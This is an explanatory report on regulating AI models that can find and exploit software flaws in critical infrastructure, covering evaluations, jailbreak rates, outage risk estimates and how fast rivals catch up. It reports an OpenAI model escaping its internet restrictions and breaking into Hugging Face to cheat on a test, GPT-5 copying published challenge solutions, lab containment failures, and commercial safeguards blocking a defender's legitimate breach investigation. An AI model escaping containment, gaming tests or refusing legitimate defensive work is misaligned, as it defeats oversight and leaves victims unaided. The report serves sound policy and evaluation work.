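# Regulating AI that can attack critical infrastructure when rivals can build it elsewhere

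## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Some AI models can find flaws in widely used software and turn those flaws into working attacks. Banks, hospitals, power companies and water utilities depend on that software, so governments have begun to ask what to require of developers before they test such a model, release it or sell it abroad. The people who repair the software want the same model because it can find those flaws. A government also can't write rules for other countries' companies, so if a rival abroad can build an equally good model a few months later, restricting its own companies may do more harm than good.

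On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Much of the later argument refers back to this case. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave it to eleven partners, among them Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws first. Giving vetted defenders a model before everyone else is called staged access. Anthropic itself chose to limit access, and according to a footnote in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, even its own safety policy had not required this.

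### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A model is cyber-capable when it can find or exploit software flaws at least as well as a skilled human specialist. Mythos Preview was a frontier model in April, and Anthropic did not build it as a hacking tool. The company attributes its skill at breaking software to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. This is awkward for regulators because a developer who tries to make a model better at programming will tend to make it better at hacking too.

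A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send in requests, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The developer can't shut off those copies, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025), an expert review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

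A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Crashing a machine does not give the attacker control of it. But in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic most. That ability used to be scarce. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

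A patch is a corrected version of the software, and it protects only those who install it. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the developer, who then publishes a patch. Attackers can then learn of the flaw too, while thousands or millions of organisations still have to update. Many are slow for good reasons. A hospital or a water utility, for example, often cannot take a system offline. In a survey that the think tank IAPS cites in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, only 15 percent of organisations patched their operational technology (the systems that control physical processes, such as pumps and turbines) monthly or more often. The average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it overstates the danger of a typical flaw, but a utility that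 patches every quarter can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. One common kind is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and blocks the dangerous ones. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In tests described in the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Newer safeguards may do better, but a rule that relies on them should assume that some attacks will succeed.

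The US federal cybersecurity agency's glossary, CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Much of this infrastructure is small and poorly funded, unlike the dams and reactors the term brings to mind. President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, singled out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for help.

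All of this is dual use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cites cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger's remark that the first steps of attacking a network and of defending it look exactly alike. An engineer checking whether her hospital's server is open to attack may type the same request as someone who means to attack it. The safeguard usually has much less information about the person than about the request.

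### Accident and misuse

Misuse is harm that a user meant to cause. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations but succeeded against only a handful, according to Just Security. Early in 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months, according to IAPS.

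An accident is harm that nobody intended, including harm a model does while acting outside its instructions. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test got around the restrictions on its internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models, to cheat on the test. No user had asked it to do that. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures of containment (the barriers that keep something dangerous inside the place where people study it), as LawAI, a legal research institute, noted in August. The UK institute is a government body that tests models for danger, so expertise and good intentions are evidently not enough to prevent these failures.

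The two kinds of harm call for different rules, largely because they arise at different times. A rule about release comes too late to prevent an accident in testing. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement, and requiring a licence to sell the model would not have affected what happened in those weeks. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, yet Anthropic's system card describes problematic actions by early internal versions, so one day of review was useful but evidently not enough.

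A containment rule, by contrast, can keep a model from escaping a laboratory but does nothing to stop a paying customer from misusing it with a jailbreak. A regulator trying to prevent misuse has to look at who gets access, what the safeguards block and how well the developer guards the weights.

Some cases belong to both. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Presumably nobody at the vendor intended that, but anything such a group then did with the model would be deliberate.

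### The two errors

If a government requires too little, a developer could sell a cyber-capable model to the public with weak safeguards. The number of people who can build an exploit would then grow from a small group of specialists to roughly anyone with an account, while hospitals and utilities would patch no faster than before. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access to them, and many small organisations have networks like that. Too little control can also lead to damage without a release, as it did at Hugging Face, when a developer tests a powerful model behind barriers that don't hold.

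Too much control does harm in several ways. In the Hugging Face incident, restrictions delayed a defender and led it to use a foreign product. When the company's staff investigated the break-in, they first tried commercial Western frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the work. They then succeeded with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. Williamson takes this as a warning against hasty new laws. The incident is somewhat weaker evidence than he suggests, because the safeguards were the companies' own and no government had ordered them. It still shows the harm a badly aimed restriction does, whoever imposes it, and that the restricted help was available elsewhere to a victim and therefore presumably to an attacker.

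The remaining route is for the work itself to move. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist and former US energy official Koonin (2026) warns that a laboratory that found domestic supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". The government would then be unable to monitor or control the model. Koonin presents this as a possibility and names no laboratory that has done it.

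Sometimes the two errors are too much regulation and too little, and the right amount lies somewhere in between. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an abandoned May draft of the order would have let the government have a new model for up to 90 days before the developer passed it to other trusted partners; some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the president signed an order that set it at 30. Each extra day gives officials longer to examine the model but delays access for the partners, who are supposed to include the people who defend critical infrastructure.

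But a single rule can also make both errors at once. If developers needed a licence before selling a hosted cyber-capable model, a careful firm would apply and wait, and so would its customers in the power industry. A careless firm that tested its models behind weak barriers would break no rule, because it had sold nothing yet, and anyone could still download a foreign open-weight model with similar skills. Koonin similarly complains that attempts at comprehensive control burden the firms that comply and give everyone else an illusion of safety. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, which is much friendlier to regulation, also warns that safeguards work as a strategy only if all models with the dangerous capability have them, including Chinese open models. The July incident involved both errors even without a law. The barriers around the OpenAI model were too weak, and the safeguards on the models that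 Hugging Face turned to for help were too strict. More regulation in general, or less, would have fixed at most one of these problems.

### Who decides, and what they favour

Developers decide first, often by default. Anthropic chose who would get Mythos Preview and on what terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company has since proposed a law that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model.

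The June US executive order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to show those models to the government before release. The order's release provisions cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). A company could therefore be free to release a model in the US and still need permission to offer it abroad.

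Legislatures have mostly worked on stronger government powers over AI. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). California and New York have passed narrower laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

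Foreign governments also decide how to regulate AI, whether or not Washington consults them. The European Union regulates it through its AI Act. European allies, who got little access to Mythos, have asked why a private American firm should make choices that affect their security. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights with its government's consent, that changes what every other country's rules can achieve.

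People who want to restrict early would have a regulator license these models, or block them until the developer shows they are safe. They often compare this to approving new drugs. They argue that some harms are too large to wait for and learn from.

Others would restrict little and build resilience. Koonin expects capable models to arrive no matter what any one country does, so he would require openness from domestic laboratories, harden critical infrastructure and keep American developers in the lead. Williamson adds that defenders should have access to the most capable models, including open ones.

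A third camp wants governments to build the capacity now to act later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) ask governments to avoid heavy rules for now and to spend almost without limit on expert staff, reporting channels and flexible legal powers. They point out that these take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

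## Measuring what a model can do to critical infrastructure

People who want to restrict these models early and people who want to wait disagree partly about how much damage the models could do. A developer's announcement won't settle that. Testers first have to find out what a model can do in a laboratory. Someone then has to compare that with what attackers could already do without it, estimate how often a break-in would cause a blackout or close a hospital, and check that estimate against real attacks. The laboratory work is by far the most advanced of these steps.

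### Isolated tasks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a small, self-contained system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges used by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

A success rate depends heavily on which tasks the tester picked, so the institute also converts its results into time. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by February 2026 this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

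By that point the test was becoming too easy to measure what models could do. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). AISI set the limit because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate a time.

The security firm Irregular found something similar with a newer OpenAI model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score is probably the most informative of the three for infrastructure, because the other two tests can't measure further progress and operators depend on noticing intruders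 in time.

### Flaws in real code

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester describes a flaw to the model and measures how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever the attacker wants. In July UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran this test on Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

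ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't test the separate skill of finding flaws, which is harder to measure. In June, the research group Epoch AI looked for public tests of this skill and found that the best models already scored close to the maximum on every one it found. Evaluators have mostly had to count the flaws that companies find in their own products, and those counts also depend on how hard the companies look.

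### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack combines many steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry one out, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network with a target inside it. AISI's first, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small company, with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for the first result and from 26 to 88 percent for the second. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and by July the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

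The second range, "Cooling Tower", is closest to critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers that an intruder has to cross first, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the most direct public evidence that a model can attack such systems by itself, but it is thin because it comes from ten attempts on one simulated system that nobody was defending.

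Both ranges contained a route that their builders had planted. On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range with no planted route and much stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for that model, longer than the five-hour headline suggests, and a cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

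Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, management and research. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

Several features of the test are reasons to discount the result somewhat. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, a stage the designers had meant to require. The network was small and tidy, whereas real networks have cloud services, users who make mistakes and forgotten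 old equipment, some of which would help an attacker.

The result matters for a limit that OpenAI set itself. Under its safety policy, one way for a model to reach the top danger level, Critical, is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two test results are compatible because Zero Energy was hardened but had the gaps just described, though a rule that refers to hardened targets would need to define how hardened they must be.

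AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests to see the most they could do. Paying customers get a model with its safeguards on. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks for forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests, down from 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. In practice they are not independent, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a stricter refusal setting for users flagged as high risk. A regulator needs both kinds of result, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

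### Capability gain

A model that can break into a network adds little danger if attackers already have a tool that is as good and as cheap. Capability gain is how much more a user can do with the new model than with the best tools already available. The ideal experiment would give similar groups of people the same targets, time and money, let only some of them use the model, and compare what they achieved. Public evaluations rarely do this. AISI, for instance, did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Analysts therefore have to estimate capability gain by comparing models with each other.

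The most careful public attempt is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and extrapolated the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April, about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, and Epoch traced part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

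Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. The increase seems to be due to the model, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

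The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already run several AI scanners over the code before they tried Mythos Preview, which allows a rough comparison. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one library, and it had already been searched very thoroughly. Mozilla, whose browser is also well tested, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that the gain in finding flaws lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which seems about right. Those improvements still save both attackers and defenders a lot of time.

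Another difficulty is deciding how much of a result to credit to the model. A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, often called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, runs the code it writes and feeds back the results. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and set a very small open model to find them. With a full set of hand-built tools, the system found all nine. Without those tools, the model could not trigger any of them, though it identified the right line of code for two.

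The perfect score means little, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had tuned their tools on the same nine flaws. The tools also have to do more for a very small model than they would for a frontier model. But the researchers cite separate work in which tools made a large difference with stronger models. A single model passed from 20 to 80 percent of 89 computer tasks, depending on the harness.

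Their other experiment tested how jailbreaks are scored. They made 225 automated jailbreak attempts on each of two older models and had another AI model judge the answers. The judge counted 40 percent of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read those answers found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. The judge had often counted neatly organised refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o the judge's figure was 60.9 percent and the researcher's was 45.8 percent, so the size of the error differed greatly between the models. Only one person read the answers, and three automated graders using a stricter published standard put Claude's rate between 1.9 and 11.6 percent, so the true rate may be slightly above zero. All three gave GPT-4o a much higher rate.

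An evaluator who wants to measure capability gain should run the new model and the best existing one in the same harness, with the same budget, and have people read at least a sample of the supposed successes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks makes a similar comparison. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gets an equivalent result in an equivalent harness, in reasonable time and without extra expert help.

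Even a good measurement of how much a model helps attackers goes out of date as the best available tools improve. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that an open-weight model now matches Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges. On similar tasks, an attacker now gains little from using Mythos 5 instead of the open-weight model, which is free to download.

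### From a flaw to an outage

Most break-ins to a power company's computers don't cause an outage. The attacker usually gets into the office network first. Many operators keep the computers that run pumps, turbines or circuit breakers separate from that network, so the attacker then has to find a way to reach them. Causing physical damage or a shutdown from there takes knowledge of the particular plant, and safety equipment may still prevent it. Even if the attack succeeds, the operator may recover quickly, for example by switching to manual control.

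A rough estimate assigns each link a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier links have already succeeded. The numbers below are invented.

| Link | Probability | Evidence from AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.5 | Exploit tests; "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" start after this point |
| Reaching the control systems | 0.2 | Simulated networks, without people defending them |
| Physical effect | 0.1 | "Cooling Tower" only |
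| Failed recovery | 0.5 | None |

Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one lasting outage for every 200 serious attempts.

Suppose that nobody knows the third number, and that informed guesses range from 0.01 to 0.4. The overall risk then ranges from 0.0005 to 0.02, or from one attempt in 2,000 to one in 50. If 0.01 and 0.4 are equally likely, their average is 0.205 and the overall risk is about 0.01, twice the original estimate. An analyst who chose 0.1 because it seemed moderate would underestimate the risk by half without noticing.

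The same arithmetic helps in deciding which test results deserve attention. If a new model raises the chance of entry from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk per attempt rises from 0.005 to 0.009. Entry already succeeded half the time, so improving it can at most double the risk. If the model instead raises the chance of a physical effect from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk quadruples to 0.02. Modest progress on industrial controls can therefore matter more than a large gain on office networks, but most public tests cover office networks.

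The chain leaves out the number of attempts, which also matters. Twenty serious attempts a year at 0.005 each would produce one lasting outage a decade. If cheap models raised that to 400 attempts, the same probabilities would produce two a year. This is a reasonable worry when a run costs $168, although that is the price of a simulated attack, not a real one.

The attempts may not be independent either. Utilities often buy the same software, so a single flaw could let an attacker into dozens of them at once. Even if the average number of outages stayed the same, simultaneous outages would be worse than outages spread over years, because neighbouring utilities couldn't lend each other crews and spare parts.

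Some outages skip links in the chain. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution. The chain is even shorter for a hospital or a bank, because its ordinary computers are the critical ones and losing patient records or payments is already an outage. Someone estimating the danger to hospitals should probably drop the middle two links and give much more attention to the first.

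The cost of an outage is about as uncertain as its probability. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but crews restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, did more than $10 billion in damage according to a White House assessment, much of it to companies that nobody had specifically targeted. If each attempt has a 0.005 chance of causing an outage, the expected loss per attempt is $5 million for an outage costing $1 billion and $50 million for one on the scale of NotPetya. Most attempts would cost far less than these averages, but a few would be ruinous.

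### Checking the estimate against real attacks

The estimate should roughly fit what has already happened. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it between January and May 2026. Suppose, unrealistically, that each was a successful entry by someone who wanted to cause an outage. The probabilities of the remaining links multiply to 0.01, so the invented numbers imply an average of two lasting outages over those five months. If there were none, that would be mild evidence that the numbers are too high, since an average of two produces zero about 13 percent of the time. The real evidence is weaker still, because many of those attackers surely wanted data or money rather than an outage.

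Records of AI misuse are newer and less complete. The Chinese campaign of 2025 and the Mexican break-ins of early 2026 were espionage or theft, and neither caused a blackout. By September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, though the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

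Three weeks later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen such a rise across several sectors since September. The attackers mostly used ready-made software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

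These dates are a reason not to be reassured by a few quiet months after a release. Attackers need time to build tools around a model, and many wait for a cheap copy, so GPT-5.5 could still lead to serious attacks even though, as some people pointed out in the spring, it had come out without causing a catastrophe. The record also probably leaves out the most careful attackers, because the attacks that investigators recognise as AI-driven tend to be clumsy.

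### Whether existing attackers already suffice

Sceptics can draw on much of the same evidence. The NCSC found that the November attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what happened. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* attributes three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British critical infrastructure to hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran. Governments like these have had skilled hackers for decades. If they haven't caused a long blackout in Britain, it is probably because they fear the response or are saving their access for a war, and a better model would not change either of those reasons.

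The usual reply is that AI increases the number of attackers and the number of targets worth attacking. The NCSC describes the new tools as faster than people, exhaustive in their searches and cheap to run at scale. A small water utility with an old, unpatched system used to be fairly safe because no skilled person would spend a week attacking it, but it loses that protection when AI can do a week of skilled work for a few hundred dollars. The agency expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Criminals or extremists who couldn't previously carry out such attacks may not share a government's reasons for restraint.

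The sceptics are also right that current tools are easy to detect, and GPT-6 Astra's middling score on evasion is consistent with this. But easy detection only helps organisations that monitor their systems, and rural hospitals, unlike large banks, often can't afford to. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

A full assessment of a model's risk has to subtract the benefit to defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tells developers to weigh that benefit in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

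On balance, the sceptics seem right about today's attacks and about the most capable states, and their advice to get the basics right is sound whatever models exist. They are less convincing about small operators, and they have no good answer yet to Zero Energy, where the models devised their own techniques instead of trying known weaknesses. Nobody has counted the attacks that people attempted and abandoned for lack of skill, though such a count would be very useful.

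### How a wrong estimate shows itself

Testers often discover overestimates by reading the transcript of a test. CAISI did this for a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had sometimes looked up a published solution online and submitted the answer. Riegler and colleagues similarly found that an early version of their own software had reported a perfect score after reading the names of the flaws from comments in the code. Another sign of an overestimate is a success that disappears when the tester adds a realistic defence or removes the specialised tools.

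A perfect score usually means that the estimate is too low, because the test can't measure ability beyond that point. The estimate is usually also too low if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, which AISI saw on its ranges even at 100 million tokens per attempt. The highest achievable score can be well below 100 percent. In ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, only about 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so a model that scores 60 percent may be close to the maximum. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, as Mythos Preview did on "Cooling Tower" in April.

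Riegler and colleagues advise treating any developer's result as a lower bound, because someone with a better harness or more money may get more out of the same model. They want developers to publish the conditions of each test so that others can see what the testers didn't try. Testers' precautions can also lower scores. AISI has tightened internet access during its evaluations after some of its test agents acted against real people, but real attackers will have internet access.

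Estimates also become outdated quickly. At the doubling rate that AISI measured in February, the tasks a model can complete grow about threefold in eight months. An assessment from April would be badly out of date by December, even if it was accurate when written.

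## Estimating how soon rivals will have the same capability

How long a dangerous model stays hard to replace matters to a regulator almost as much as how dangerous it is. Lead time is the number of months between one developer reaching a capability and a rival offering the same. An American rule can keep a skill from attackers only until someone outside its reach offers that skill, so the lead time limits how much good the rule can do for any one model. (This treats the lead time as fixed, though a rule may also change what rivals do.)

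Defenders can use this lead time to find and fix vulnerabilities before rivals have the same capability. Anthropic's partners used their lead time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The time needed depends on who has to act. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think software makers such as Mozilla might have needed only a few weeks. A water utility that patches once a quarter would complete one round of patching, or perhaps two, in a four-month lead.

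### How rivals catch up

The obvious way for a rival to gain the capability is to train a similar model independently, which takes chips, electricity, skilled people and a great deal of money. Much of the expense is in the base model, which learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training, in which the model then practises tasks and gets feedback, can go quickly. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Moonshot AI likewise took just over three months to turn Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's June model on AISI's new ranges. A government that watches only for huge new training runs could miss such an improvement.

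A developer can also train its model by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many requests and using the replies as training examples. The stronger model's owner can slow this by closing suspicious accounts, capping requests and hiding the model's reasoning. Even so, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House's select committee on China, reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers had harvested American models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice.

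Outsiders have trouble checking how much of a model's capability was copied from other companies' models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so if the researchers are right, the copying took about two months. A distilled model may still outperform its source on some tasks. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that the older GLM 5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on a private set of ten break-in scenarios. Either the allegation is wrong or Z.ai added a good deal of its own.

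Nobody could distil Mythos Preview without first getting access to it, and a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few exploits to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. If that is correct, staged access and safeguards both prevent misuse and lengthen the lead over rivals.

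Someone who steals a model's weights has its capability the same day, without having to train anything. American accusations against Chinese developers have mostly concerned harvesting models' answers rather than stealing weights, but weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

A model's size slows down anyone trying to steal it over a network. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines storing them at 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take about 26 days, which gives someone a chance to notice. An employee could copy them to a disk drive much faster. Published measurements of the gap may also miss theft, because a spy agency has no reason to release a model it stole.

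A capability spreads as it gets cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and the House committees report that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, so the true costs may be higher. Scarce chips keep prices up, and the largest models need expensive hardware, though an attacker can rent it.

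Even so, the prices are low enough for ordinary criminals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering patches that had not yet reached users. An attacker doesn't always need the best model. According to public reports that the House committees cite, whoever broke into several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

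### Measuring the gap

Evaluators measure the gap in months by finding the older American model that a new rival matches and counting the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. It was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, and on the simulated company network "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using tests of hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

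Developers like to publish tests on which they do well, and public test questions may have been in a model's training data. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so its figure is a more trustworthy measure of general ability. The figure is less useful for a cyber rule, because hacking makes up only a fifth of the total.

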